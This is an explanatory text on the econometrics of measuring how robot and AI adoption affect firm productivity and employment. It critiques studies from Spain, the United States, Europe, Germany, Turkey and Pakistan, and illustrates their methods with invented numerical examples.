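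Firms with more highly educated staff were less likely to buy robots than others of the same size. A firm where 15 per cent of workers had a five-year degree was about 3 percentage points less likely to do so than a similar firm where 5 per cent did. Koch and colleagues suggest that such firms do more complex work, which robots cannot easily take over. In the British survey of AI use, by contrast, firms with higher wages, and so probably more skilled staff, were more likely to use AI. Robots are used for welding and lifting and AI for writing and analysis, so they attract different firms.

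To estimate the effect of robots, Koch and colleagues combined difference-in-differences with reweighting. They estimated each firm's propensity score, p, from the previous year's sales, productivity, growth in both, capital, skills, research spending, trade and ownership. They then gave each adopter a weight of 1/p and each non-adopter a weight of 1/(1 − p). An invented population of 100 large and 400 small firms shows how this works:

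| | Chance of adopting | Adopters | After weighting | Non-adopters | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 0.4 | 40 | 40 / 0.4 = 100 | 60 | 60 / 0.6 = 100 |
| Small firms | 0.1 | 40 | 40 / 0.1 = 400 | 360 | 360 / 0.9 = 400 |

Before weighting, half of the adopters are large firms, compared with one in seven of the non-adopters. After weighting, one in five firms is large in both groups. But each small adopter then counts ten times, so a few unusual firms can sway the result.

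By this method, robots raised output by 20 to 25 per cent within four years. Firms reported their robot use only every four years, so some may have had robots for up to three years longer than assumed, and Koch and colleagues say the cautious reading is "within seven years". Employment rose by around 10 per cent, so output per worker rose by less than output, roughly 12 per cent in the reweighted estimates. Firms also reported their own prices, so high prices are less likely to be mistaken for high productivity in these figures than in most.

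Koch and colleagues checked for earlier trends by testing whether firms that had robots four years later already produced more. In the simplest estimate, their output was about 7 per cent higher. After reweighting, the difference was still about 7 per cent, but it was less precise and no longer statistically significant. They took this as reassurance, but it is weak because the estimate had not shrunk, and some of the measured gain may have begun before the robots arrived. Allowing for this earlier difference lowers the output gain to about 21 per cent.

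Competition between adopters and non-adopters could also inflate the estimate. Suppose an adopter grows from 100 to 112 by taking 12 from a rival, which shrinks from 100 to 88. Difference-in-differences gives 12 − (−12) = 24, twice what the adopter gained. Koch and colleagues found signs of such losses. When robot users' share of an industry's sales rose from zero to half, output at firms without robots fell by 11 to 13 per cent and their employment by about 10 per cent.

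The effect on total factor productivity (TFP) was much smaller, at roughly 0.4 to 1 per cent for each year of robot use. Much of the extra output evidently came from extra inputs, including the robots themselves. In one set of estimates, only exporters gained. The effect was far larger in a VoxEU summary of an earlier version, which reported that TFP in a group of long-lived firms tripled between 1990 and 2016 and would only have doubled without robots. But in the later version, Spanish manufacturing TFP fell by a quarter between 1994 and 2007, so the earlier figure is a poor guide to what robots contributed.

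### Firms that adopt at different dates

Difference-in-differences is simplest when all adopters start in the same year. When they start at different times, the standard regression can use early adopters as a comparison for later ones, which biases the estimate if the effect grows over time. Suppose a technology raises output by 2 per cent in its first year, 4 per cent in its second and 6 per cent in its third. Firm A adopts in 2022 and firm B in 2024. Between 2023 and 2024, B's output rises by 2 per cent because it adopts, and A's also rises by about 2 per cent because its gains are still growing. Comparing the two gives an estimated effect of zero.

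Newer methods avoid this by comparing each group of adopters only with firms that do not have the technology yet, and averaging the results. Researchers still have to decide whether to compare them with firms that never adopt, firms that adopt later, or both. Firms that never adopt are usually more numerous and remain available to the end of the data. Later adopters are more likely to resemble the adopters, since they will soon make the same choice, but fewer are left for comparison as they adopt.

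### AI spending in the United States

The choice makes a large difference in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026). The paper links payments made through Ramp, a company that handles business cards and bills, to headcounts that the data firm Revelio Labs estimates from online professional profiles. The sample covers 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. A firm counts as an adopter from the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 on AI. By that definition, 5,633 firms adopted AI and 15,926 never did.

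Before adoption, the median adopter's headcount was growing by 6.0 per cent a year, compared with 1.6 per cent at never-adopters. Adopters also paid higher salaries, and 34 per cent of them had venture capital, against 9.5 per cent of never-adopters. Kharazian and colleagues measured growth just before adoption for adopters, but in December 2024 for never-adopters. However, adopters were also growing faster than never-adopters in the same calendar months.

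Kharazian and colleagues split adopters by their AI spending per employee in the first three months. The lower two-thirds (light users) averaged $2.78 a month, and the top third (heavy users) averaged $33.67. The table gives the estimated effect on headcount over the two years after adoption. It also shows how many of the 11 earlier months failed the pre-trend check, meaning the two groups already differed by a statistically significant amount.

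| Comparison group | Light users: effect | Months failed | Heavy users: effect | Months failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-adopters | 6.5% | 11 of 11 | 12.6% | 8 of 11 |
| Not-yet-adopters | −0.6% | 0 of 11 | 10.2% | 3 of 11 |

For light users, the apparent effect of AI disappears when the comparison group includes firms that had not yet adopted it. The estimate is then −0.6 per cent, which is not statistically different from zero. Light users were already growing faster than firms that never adopted AI, so comparing them only with those firms would have made that growth look like an effect of AI.

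For heavy users, most of the estimate remains, but three of the 11 months still fail the check, whereas about one in 20 would fail by chance. Headcount changes slowly, so the three failures may come from a single episode, but they still give reason to doubt that the two groups were on the same path. Heavy users in the information sector, which includes software and media, have no failed months and an effect of 13.4 per cent. This is the study's cleanest result, although the smaller sample makes failures harder to detect. No other sector shows a statistically significant effect.

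The later estimates are also large enough to call for caution. Among heavy users, the estimated effect on headcount is about 21 per cent after one year and 57 per cent after two, though with wide confidence intervals. These firms initially spent about $400 per employee a year on AI, or 0.3 per cent of their average salary. A cheap tool can be very useful, but heavy users were also small, with 27 employees on average, and a start-up that has just raised money may use it both to buy AI and to hire people. Kharazian and colleagues adjusted only for sector, having found that further controls did little to improve the pre-trend checks.

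The way they sorted firms may add to the problem. They divided AI spending by headcount in the month before adoption, so a firm that shrinks before it adopts is more likely to count as a heavy user. A firm that spends $1,000 a month would be a heavy user with 30 employees and a light user with 300. The comparison group for heavy users, which consists of firms that had not yet adopted, may therefore contain too many slow-growing firms, which would make the early adopters look better.

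All of these estimates concern headcount at one payment company's customers. A firm that increases its staff by 10 per cent and its output by 5 per cent has lower labour productivity than before, so the results provide little evidence on whether AI made these firms more productive.

### AI and productivity in Ireland and Colombia

In *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, Siedschlag and Duran (2025) measured productivity itself, using data on Irish firms from 2013 to 2024. They matched adopters to similar non-adopters and used local projections, which estimate the effect separately for each year after adoption. This method can show whether gains come early or late and whether they last, without assuming a pattern in advance.

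The average gains were small, delayed and short-lived. The delay fits the productivity J-curve, but the fading does not, since the J-curve predicts that gains keep building once firms have reorganised. One possible reason for the fading is that the longest-run estimates include only the earliest adopters of AI, who bought an older technology. It is too early to tell whether gains will also fade for firms that adopted in 2023.

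Siedschlag and Duran found larger, faster and more lasting gains at firms that used AI for marketing, administration or computer security, and at those that automated workflows. The gains may depend more on having a specific use for AI than on having AI at all. But better-run firms may be more likely to find such a use. Also, when researchers divide firms in many ways, some groups will show large gains by chance.

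In Colombia, the estimate is much larger. In *Early AI Adoption and Firm Productivity Growth in a Middle-Income Economy*, Duran-Vanegas reweighted manufacturers so that adopters and non-adopters had similar productivity paths beforehand, and found that AI adoption was associated with 16 per cent higher labour productivity growth over 2016–2019. The data on AI use come from a 2019 survey, so some firms may have adopted AI after their productivity grew. Similar productivity paths before 2016 would not rule this out.

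### Listed companies before and after ChatGPT

Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, studied 13,331 listed companies worldwide from 2010 to 2025. They used a language model to find statements in earnings calls that a company was actually using or investing in AI, and counted the company as an adopter after two consecutive quarters with such statements. The model agreed with human labels on 87 per cent of 500 test sentences. Adopters were already larger and growing faster before they adopted AI, so Rice and Guerrini paired each one with a company in the same sector and quarter that never adopted AI and had similar size, margins, debt and growth over the previous two years.

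After adoption, employment growth was about 1 percentage point a year lower than at the matched companies, and revenue growth about 1.1 points lower. Growth in revenue per employee barely changed. The pre-trend check showed no earlier divergence in employment growth, but Rice and Guerrini had chosen the pairs partly for their similar growth, which makes this result less reassuring. They found acceptable matches for only 1,296 of the 2,756 adopters, so the results may not hold for companies that had no close equivalent.

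The averages combine two periods with different results. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, growth in revenue per employee was 1.4 points lower at adopters than at their partners. Afterwards it was 1.6 points higher, though this difference is only marginally significant. Rice and Guerrini interpret the change as the two halves of a J-curve. But companies that adopted before late 2018 count only towards the first period, and those that adopted from late 2022 onwards only towards the second. The change could therefore reflect better technology among later adopters, even if the earlier ones never recovered.

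Acharya, Shao and Xu, in *AI and Productivity*, reached a more favourable result for the years before ChatGPT. They used records of software installations to date AI adoption at 518 American listed companies with patents, and compared them with never-adopters and not-yet-adopters between 2011 and 2021. TFP was about 5.6 per cent higher at adopters after adoption. In an event study, which traces differences year by year around adoption, they found no earlier divergence in patenting, but productivity could still have diverged. The conflict with Rice and Guerrini's result for their early period may also come from the measures, since a company that discusses AI with investors has not necessarily installed machine-learning software, and revenue per employee is not TFP.

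### Firms that adopt because they expect to grow

Matching firms on past performance, even perfectly, doesn't account for what a firm knows about its future. Suppose two furniture makers have the same size, productivity and growth for five years, so matching would pair them and they would pass any pre-trend check. In January one of them wins a large contract from a hotel chain, and in March it buys robots to help fulfil it. Its output rises by 30 per cent that year, while the other firm's rises by 3 per cent. If the first firm had added extra shifts instead of robots, its output would still have grown by 22 per cent. The robots therefore added 8 percentage points to its growth, but the difference-in-differences estimate would be 27.

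Using not-yet-adopters as the comparison group does not solve this, because a firm that will buy robots in two years has no contract to fulfil now. It may even have postponed the purchase because it expected a poor year. The estimates of TFP in Spain depend on the related assumption that firms cannot adopt robots quickly in response to good news about demand or productivity, but a firm that anticipates the news has time to order them.

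A company's existing plans can also make a technology look worse than it is. Rice and Guerrini warn that a company may announce its use of AI while already planning to restructure. If it then cuts jobs, the estimated effect of AI will include some cuts that would have happened anyway.

Researchers could ask managers for sales forecasts before adoption and match firms on those as well. This would separate the furniture makers, but a forecast may already include the gains a manager expects from the technology. Matching such a firm with one that expects equal growth for other reasons would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

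## Natural experiments that separate adoption from firm quality

Matching firms on past performance cannot account for firms that adopt a technology because they expect to grow. Researchers can avoid this problem by using what economists call an instrument, a factor that led some firms to adopt for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a cable that happened to reach one town before another. Studies of AI that use instruments have produced estimates ranging from a 44 per cent loss of productivity to sales more than three times as high, so the results depend heavily on how good each instrument is and which firms respond to it.

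### How an instrument works

An instrument must be relevant, meaning that it changes how many firms adopt, which researchers can check in the data. It must also satisfy the exclusion restriction, meaning that it is related to performance only through adoption. Researchers have to argue for this second condition, because checking it directly would require knowing how firms would have performed without the technology.

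Suppose the supplier of a new technology chooses by lottery which towns get a sales office. Some firms would buy the technology with or without an office nearby, some would buy it only with one nearby, and the rest would never buy it. The figures below are invented.

| Type of firm | Share of firms | Output without the technology | Output with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts anyway | 20% | 120 | 130 |
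| Adopts only if there is an office | 10% | 100 | 105 |
| Never adopts | 70% | 95 | 97 |

Average output is 103 in towns with an office and 102.5 in towns without one. The office raises the share of adopters from 20 to 30 per cent, so the estimated effect is

(103 − 102.5) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 5

This is the gain of the firms in the middle row. If half of the firms are in each kind of town, adopters average 125 and other firms about 95, so simply comparing the two groups would give a very different answer, a gap of 30.

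Economists call the firms in the middle row compliers and the result a local average treatment effect. Firms that adopt anyway gain 10 in this example, but they adopt in both kinds of town, so their gain cancels out of the comparison. These firms make up two-thirds of the adopters in towns with an office and all of them elsewhere, so even a sound instrument can leave out most of the early adopters.

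A small breach of the exclusion restriction can cause a large error. If the sales office also repairs ordinary machines and so adds 0.3 to every firm's output, the difference between the towns rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the estimate rises from 5 to 8. The extra 0.3 adds 3 to the estimate because the calculation divides it by the share of firms that changed their decision, which is 10 per cent. The error would be larger still if the instrument changed fewer firms' decisions.

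### AI in American factories

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, by McElheran and colleagues, uses a Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The survey covered machine vision, self-driving factory vehicles, AI-enabled robots and the use of AI in tasks such as maintenance and sales forecasting. About 23 per cent of American plants used some AI, but mostly for a small part of their work.

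The researchers combined the answers into an index and measured it in standard deviations. If AI use were a yes-or-no measure, with 23 per cent answering yes, moving from no to yes would be a change of 1/√(0.23 × 0.77), or about 2.4 standard deviations. The next table shows how much higher value added was when AI use was one standard deviation higher, as the researchers added controls.

| Controls (each row adds to those above) | Difference in value added |
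|---|---|
| Other data analysis software | +10% |
| Computer equipment and cloud services | +8% |
| Size, industry, energy use and membership of a larger firm | +0.6%, not significant |
| Management, skills, type of production and plant age | −0.3%, not significant |
| Capital stock | −1.3% |

The first two rows compare total value added, so they mostly reflect big plants using more AI. Among plants of similar size in the same industry, the link between AI use and value added almost disappears. The last row also accounts for capital, so it compares total factor productivity (TFP). Plants that used more AI also had more equipment, and their TFP was 1.33 per cent lower than that of similar plants.

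The plants that used more AI had not been unusually productive beforehand, once the researchers held other traits constant. Labour productivity in 2019 had a weak negative relationship with AI use in 2021, and growth in value added between 2019 and 2021 had no clear relationship with it. This counts against simple reverse causality. But the controls include management and predictive software, so good plants could still have adopted AI because they were well managed and already used such software. The survey also did not record when each plant began using AI. A plant that adopted it in 2018 might have had low productivity in 2019 because adopting it disrupted production.

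### The expertise instrument

McElheran and colleagues based their instrument on managers' answers to a question about what had prevented or delayed AI use. Plants whose managers reported a lack of AI expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations lower on the AI index than similar plants whose managers did not. The difference is almost five times its standard error, so the instrument is relevant.

The case for the exclusion restriction is that knowing about AI is different from knowing how to run a factory. Most plant managers had held their jobs for more than five years, and few firms would have hired a manager for skill in AI in 2016, because computers had only just begun to beat people on a standard test of image recognition. The researchers also controlled for management practices and the share of workers with degrees, which should capture much of a plant's general competence.

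Plants without a reported lack of expertise had value added 0.064 log points lower than similar plants, or about 6 per cent. Dividing this by the difference in AI use gives the effect of one standard deviation more AI:

−0.0639 / 0.0827 = −0.77 log points

That is a fall of about 54 per cent in labour productivity. With capital held constant, the estimate is −0.587, a fall of 44 per cent in TFP, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 65 per cent.

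The same method suggests that AI use raised stocks of half-finished goods, increased the number of robots and cut employment by about 43 per cent. It also suggests that AI use cut profits by 11.3 million dollars, about as much as the average plant earned. These results are consistent with upheaval in the factories, but they do not confirm one another, because a flaw in the instrument would affect them all.

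### Could the instrument affect productivity directly?

McElheran and colleagues found that plants with AI expertise were less productive. Greater general competence would have made them more productive, so it doesn't explain the result. But these plants may differ from others in ways that bias the result downward.

Managers at 43 per cent of American plants named cost as the main obstacle to using AI, while 28 per cent named a lack of uses, 12 per cent a lack of expertise, 9 per cent employees' attitudes and 1 per cent uncertain regulation. Almost 6 per cent reported no barrier and said that they used AI widely. The figures add up to about 100, which suggests that each manager gave one answer. If so, roughly half of the plants counted as not lacking expertise named cost instead. A plant that cannot afford AI may be doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI, while a plant that lacks only the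 expertise may already have a use for AI and the money to buy it. Some of the productivity difference could therefore have existed without AI.

Adoption could also affect the instrument. A plant that uses AI widely has had the chance to learn about it, so its manager has less reason to report a lack of expertise.

In one of two further tests, the researchers used the answer that the plant already used AI widely as a placebo instrument. Plants that gave this answer scored 0.6 standard deviations higher on the index, but the estimated effect on productivity was slightly positive and not statistically significant. Using an answer to the survey question as an instrument therefore does not automatically produce large estimated losses.

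The other test used plants where expertise should make little difference to AI use. Job shops make small, varied batches and have too little repeated data to train an AI system, while firms with a single plant often lack the scale. If the instrument affects productivity only through AI use, productivity should not vary with it at these plants. The table adds two other groups from the paper, whose productivity differences are the paper's estimated effect multiplied by the difference in AI use.

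| Plants | Difference in AI use (standard deviations) | Difference in productivity (log points) | Estimated effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.083 | −0.064 | −0.775 |
| Continuous production | 0.136 | −0.054 | −0.394, not significant |
| At least 25 years old | 0.068 | −0.097 | −1.424 |
| Job shops | −0.020, not significant | −0.021, not significant | None |
| Single-plant firms | −0.015, not significant | −0.011, not significant | None |

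The last two rows are somewhat reassuring. But the confidence interval runs from −0.082 to 0.039 for job shops and from −0.067 to 0.045 for single-plant firms. Both include −0.064, so the test cannot rule out a direct link strong enough to explain the whole result.

The other rows have two possible explanations. Continuous producers had the largest difference in AI use but a slightly smaller difference in productivity than the full sample. McElheran and colleagues attribute this to AI being well suited to plants that make a few products in large volumes. A direct link between the instrument and productivity would produce much the same figures if it were about equally strong among continuous producers and in the full sample.

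### Why the estimated loss is so large

McElheran and colleagues apply their estimate of a 44 per cent productivity loss to marginal adopters, not to the typical AI user, and describe their instrumented results as one part of a "collage of evidence". Marginal adopters are plants that used AI but would not have done so if they had lacked the expertise. They make up about 3 per cent of the sample. They were more likely than average to belong to a firm with several plants and to spend heavily on cloud computing, but 60 per cent less likely to be highly digitised and 48 per cent less likely to share a site with their head office. They may have had poor data for training an AI system and little help in making it work. The estimate excludes the firms with the most to gain, because they would have adopted AI even without the expertise.

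The researchers also attribute the difference to errors in measuring AI use, which push simple estimates towards zero, but these errors can explain only a small part of it. If the errors are random, as is usually assumed, a true effect of −0.587 would shrink to −0.013 only if they made up about 98 per cent of the variation in measured AI use left after the controls.

To show that effects of this size are possible, they cite the Indian trial of management consulting, from which they calculate that one standard deviation of better management raised TFP by about 60 per cent. But the small number of marginal plants makes their own estimate harder to believe. Across all plants, the instrument is associated with a TFP difference of 0.587 × 0.083 = 0.049 log points. If the 3 per cent of marginal plants accounted for all of it, each would have lost 0.049 / 0.03 = 1.6 log points, or 80 per cent of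 its TFP. The 3 per cent counts only plants that moved into the upper half of AI users. If other plants increased their use by smaller amounts, this calculation overstates the loss at each plant. The evidence that AI caused losses at some plants is still better than the evidence for how large those losses were.

The losses were concentrated at plants at least 25 years old. At younger plants, the estimated effect on TFP was slightly positive but not statistically significant. Older plants that adopted AI also gave up some management practices, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues divide a 32 per cent loss by a 68 per cent loss to calculate that this explains roughly half of the TFP loss at older plants. The share is nearer a third in logarithms, the scale on which such losses add up.

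They also estimated spillovers inside large companies, finding that one standard deviation more AI use at a firm's other plants raised a plant's labour productivity by about 40 per cent. Comparing a plant that uses AI with a sister plant that does not would therefore understate the benefit of AI. This estimate relies on the same survey answer, so the doubts about the instrument apply to it too.

### Losses first, growth later

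McElheran and colleagues also followed about 55,000 manufacturing firms without using an instrument. They assumed no firm used AI in 2012 and compared how the firms changed from then to 2017. AI use one standard deviation higher in 2017 was associated with a fall of 2.6 per cent in sales and 1.9 per cent in productivity. Firms that concentrated on new products and new markets had smaller declines.

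Firms that had used more AI grew faster between 2017 and 2021. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8 per cent more growth in employment, 0.5 per cent in revenue and 0.3 per cent in revenue per worker over the four years. These differences varied with the firm's age. The next table shows them for four ages, calculated from the paper's equations, again for one standard deviation more AI use.

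| Age of firm | Productivity change, 2012–2017 | Revenue growth, 2017–2021 | Growth in revenue per worker, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.9% | +1.1% |
| 13 years | 0.0% | +1.0% | +0.7% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.4% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | −0.2% | 0.0% |

The paper's introduction gives a gain of about 2 per cent in labour productivity for young plants. In the equation, that figure applies to a one-year-old firm, not a plant. The panel includes only firms that existed in 2012, so the 1.1 per cent in the first row is more realistic for the youngest firms in it. The difference by age is also only marginally significant for revenue per worker.

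McElheran and colleagues interpret the early loss and later growth as a J-curve, in which productivity dips before it recovers. Productivity recovered only slightly. The average firm's productivity fell 1.9 per cent by 2017 and rose 0.3 per cent over the next four years, although the two measures differ slightly. The later figures cover only firms that survived to 2021, and the researchers expect this selection to bias the results upward somewhat.

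### European firms and their American counterparts

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, found a gain from AI. They used a European Investment Bank survey of about 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States. The survey question covered big data analytics and AI together, so the results apply to both. Among European firms, 45 per cent of those with more than 250 employees used these technologies, compared with 24 per cent of those with 10 to 49.

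The study matched each European firm with American firms in the same sector and size group that had similar innovation, investment, management and outside finance. The instrument for the European firm's AI adoption was the share of those American firms that used AI. This share is a guide to how useful AI is for that kind of firm. A machinery maker in Spain might adopt AI because it has just had a good year, but its good year should not affect whether machinery makers in Ohio adopt AI.

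By this method, AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent on average, and medium and large firms gained the most. Employment did not change and wages were higher. The British survey of executives implied that AI users produced about 20 per cent more per worker than other firms. If European firms outside Britain have a similar gap, AI would account for about a fifth of it and selection for most of the rest. But the British figure has no controls and comes from a different survey, so this split is only a rough estimate.

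The choice of American firms also creates a problem. A well-managed European firm is matched with well-managed American counterparts, which are more likely to use AI, so its own good management raises its instrument. Suppose two Italian furniture makers differ only in how well they are managed. The better one's counterparts might have an adoption rate of 50 per cent and the other's 30 per cent. Suppose also that good management by itself makes the better firm 2 per cent more productive. The method would divide that 2 per cent by any extra adoption that came with it, so if adoption were 20 points higher, AI would appear to raise productivity by 10 per cent. Controlling for management would prevent this, but only if the survey measured it accurately.

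An industry boom on both sides of the Atlantic could also lead American firms to buy AI while raising the productivity of European ones. Dividing the 800 American firms evenly among four sectors and four size classes would leave only 50 in each group. If the true adoption rate in a group were 30 per cent, the measured rate could easily be 6 or 7 points too high or too low. According to heise's *Economically significant*, the comparison covered five years, and pooling several years would reduce this error somewhat.

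*AI adoption, productivity and employment* attributes the gain to capital deepening (more capital per worker) because firms did not cut jobs. If a 1 per cent rise in capital raises output by a third of 1 per cent, capital per worker would have to rise by about 12 per cent to produce the whole gain without any change in TFP. But unchanged employment is also consistent with a rise in TFP, which would increase output per worker too.

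### German firms before generative AI

*Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2023) covers 5,851 German firms, of which 409 used AI in 2018. The users were about three times as large as the other firms in sales and employment. The next table gives the difference in log sales between users and non-users with the same labour, capital and materials, so a difference of 0.01 is about 1 per cent.

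| Comparison | Simple estimate | Instrumented estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No further controls | 0.139 | Not comparable |
| Industry, age, research, new equipment and software | 0.055–0.057 | 1.18–1.23 |
| The same, with non-users weighted to resemble users | Not reported | 0.30–0.33 |
| Growth from 2017 to 2018 | 0.012 | 0.062 |
| Growth, with the same kind of weighting | Not reported | 0.044 |

Adding further controls cut the simple estimate by about 60 per cent, which suggests that much of the productivity gap came from differences between the firms. The instrumented estimate in the same row is about twenty times as large. A coefficient of 1.18 means AI more than triples the sales a firm gets from the same inputs. Czarnitzki and colleagues found such figures unintuitive and suspected unmeasured differences between firms remained.

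The researchers used three instruments: the number of AI users in a firm's industry, the firm's past spending on innovation per employee, and whether it reported internal resistance to innovation. Past spending on innovation could raise productivity by itself, and the researchers controlled for this mainly with yes-or-no questions about research and new equipment. They chose resistance because reluctant staff should hold back AI use, but firms that reported resistance were 3.5 percentage points more likely to use AI than similar firms that did not. This is probably because firms meet resistance only when they try something new, so those reporting it tend to be the innovative ones.

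Because adoption differs so little between the groups, even a small direct link between the instrument and productivity could greatly bias the estimate. If firms that met resistance were 3.5 per cent more productive for reasons unrelated to AI, that instrument alone would give an estimated effect of 0.035 / 0.035 = 1. The three instruments passed a standard test for consistent estimates, but they would also pass if all three were biased in the same direction. The growth estimates are more believable because any lasting advantage of the innovative firms cancels out. However, they cover only one year and depend on the assumption that firms using AI in 2018 had recently invested in it.

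### Cables, pipelines and robots

Instruments based on geography are useful because firms do not choose them. Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad (2015) used the rollout of a public broadband programme in Norway, which had limited funds and reached some places years before others. They found that broadband in firms raised the productivity and wages of skilled workers but worsened outcomes for unskilled ones. A firm's gain therefore depended on the workers it already had, which gives firms with more skilled workers a reason to adopt first.

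Staged access also changes which firms the estimate covers. If no firm can get broadband before the cable arrives, the compliers include every firm that adopts it once the cable is there, so the estimate applies to adopters in general. The exclusion restriction is still open to doubt, because the cable also connects the firm's customers, suppliers and competitors, who may change their behaviour.

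Bilgin and Ottaviano (2026), in *AI Unbound*, applied a similar idea to AI in Turkey between 2021 and 2024. The country laid fibre-optic cables along new natural gas pipelines, whose routes depended on energy needs rather than demand for the internet. Better connections raised AI adoption, especially in small and medium-sized firms, and the resulting AI use raised labour productivity. Large firms had been the main users before, so the estimate applies largely to firms that slow connections had held back. It suggests that their late adoption did not mean they had little to gain. However, the estimate could include gains that did not come from AI. The pipelines also brought gas, which could itself make factories more productive, and the cables let firms sell online and use cloud software.

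*Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, by Alessandra Bonfiglioli, Rosario Crinò, Harald Fadinger and Gino Gancia, studies French firms that imported industrial robots between 1994 and 2013. Employment and robot imports rose together, but when the economists isolated exposure to automation that did not come from a firm's own demand, they found that it reduced employment and raised productivity.

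The furniture maker that bought robots after winning a hotel contract shows how a simple comparison can give the wrong sign for the effect of robots on employment. Meeting the order with extra shifts would have taken about 22 per cent more workers. With robots, output grew by 30 per cent, and if the robots cut the labour needed for each piece of furniture by 15 per cent, employment rose by 1.30 × 0.85 − 1 = 10.5 per cent. The robots would seem to have created jobs, although without them the firm would have hired about twice as many people. In the Spanish study of robots, employment rose by around 10 per cent at adopters, and unexpected demand of this kind could account for some or all of that rise.

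### Why the AI estimates disagree

| Study | Technology and firms | Instrumented estimate | Firms whose adoption the instrument changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| McElheran and colleagues | AI before ChatGPT in American factories | −44% TFP per standard deviation of AI use | Plants that use AI only if they do not lack the expertise |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | AI and big data analytics in European firms outside finance | +4% labour productivity | Firms that follow the adoption pattern of similar American firms |
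| Czarnitzki and colleagues | AI before ChatGPT in German firms in many industries | +4% to more than triple the sales from given inputs | Mostly innovative firms and those in industries where AI is common |
| Bilgin and Ottaviano | AI in Turkish firms, 2021–2024 | Positive for labour productivity | Firms that lacked a fast connection, often small or medium-sized |

When the data were collected may explain some of the disagreement. The Turkish data run to 2024, by which time a firm could use a language model through a web browser without rebuilding a production line. But timing cannot explain all of it, because the American and German surveys both came before ChatGPT and gave opposite results.

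Industry probably matters more. Only about 38 per cent of the German AI users were manufacturers, and 17 per cent were in telecommunications, programming or information services. A software company can add AI to its product without stopping any machines, whereas a change at one point on a factory line can hold up the rest. That is why the American researchers looked for growing stocks of half-finished goods.

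The studies also use different measures of productivity. The European gain of 4 per cent is in labour productivity, which can rise while TFP stays the same or falls, so it does not strictly contradict the American TFP loss of 1.3 per cent in the simple estimate. The American figures are for an increase of one standard deviation in AI use, whereas the others compare users with non-users. If becoming a user is an increase of about 2.4 standard deviations, the simple American estimate becomes a loss of roughly 3 per cent.

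How long firms had used AI could explain why the estimates include both losses and gains, but none of the three studies with known estimates separates new users from experienced ones. The American survey did not record when a plant started using AI. The German survey did, but its 409 users were too few to divide by experience. The European gain came in the short run, so an initial loss is evidently not universal.

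The instruments account for the most extreme results. The American and German instruments changed AI use only slightly, so dividing by that change could turn a modest difference between firms into a very large effect. Estimates that follow changes within firms are much smaller, at −1.9 per cent for one standard deviation in the United States and between 1 and 6 per cent for users in Germany. These estimates are more plausible for an average firm, but they are more open to bias from firms that adopt because they expect to grow.

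Even with perfect instruments, the estimates could differ because they apply to different firms. AI may well have hurt an old, poorly digitised plant far from its head office and helped a large European firm whose American counterparts had already found a use for it. None of the estimates measures the effect on firms that would have adopted AI regardless of their expertise, connection or American counterparts. These firms probably include many of the earliest adopters, and their gains could be larger.

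## Trials that give firms the technology, and estimates of what non-adopters would gain

An instrumental variable shows a technology's effect only on the firms whose adoption decision it changed. In a randomised trial, researchers give the technology to firms chosen by lottery, which can include firms that would not have bought it. In one of the few such trials, most firms ignored a free tool that would have saved them money. In another, AI advice seems to have harmed weak businesses and may have helped strong ones.

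### What a lottery removes and what it leaves

Because a lottery decides which firms get the offer, firms with and without it should be equally productive, well managed and fast-growing on average. Selection therefore cannot explain a later difference between the two groups, unless the lottery happened to produce unequal groups. But the firms still decide whether to use what they receive.

Suppose researchers offer a technology to 100 of 200 firms, and the other 100 cannot get it. Of the firms offered it, 40 use it and gain 10 each, while 60 do not use it. Average output is 4 higher among the firms with the offer, which economists call the intention-to-treat effect. Using the offer as an instrument, researchers divide this effect by the share of users to get the users' average gain, 4 / 0.4 = 10. Comparing the 40 users directly with the 60 non-users would reintroduce selection bias, because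 those firms chose whether to use the technology. The trial also does not measure what the 60 non-users would have gained, although they are the firms most like never-adopters.

Most trials recruit volunteers, who differ from other firms. The trial in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Adoption in SMEs*, for example, accepts only firms that have expressed interest in improving their AI capabilities. A firm that sees no use for AI won't sign up, so randomizing among volunteers provides little evidence about what it would gain. Trials also tend to be short, so they may measure only the early part of a J-curve, when productivity falls before it rises.

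### Football makers in Sialkot

A cluster of firms in Sialkot, Pakistan, makes footballs by cutting pentagons and hexagons from sheets of artificial leather. For *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2015), Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a cutting die that wasted less of the material and gave it to a random subset of producers. The trial covered 132 firms, small and large, in 2012 and 2013, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that promotes such trials.

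The die would have brought clear net benefits to nearly every firm, but after 15 months very few were using it. Price cannot explain this, because the firms already had the die. A size threshold cannot explain it either, if nearly all of them stood to gain.

The researchers suspected that the way firms paid their workers was holding back adoption of the new die. Cutters and printers typically earned a piece rate, a fixed sum for each item, and the die slowed them down, at least at first. Suppose a cutter earns 10 rupees a ball and cuts 100 balls a day. With the new die he cuts only 90, so his daily pay falls from 1,000 rupees to 900. The die saves 5 rupees of material on each ball, or 450 a day, so the firm could pay him the missing 100 and still gain 350. Under a plain piece rate, however, the owner keeps the full 450 and the cutter is left 100 short. According to *Organizational Barriers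 to Technology Adoption*, workers who feared such a loss resisted the die.

To test this explanation, Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment among the firms that already had the die. They offered one cutter and one printer per firm a single payment of about a month's wage for showing the owner that they knew how to use the die. The sum was small for a firm, but the offer significantly raised adoption.

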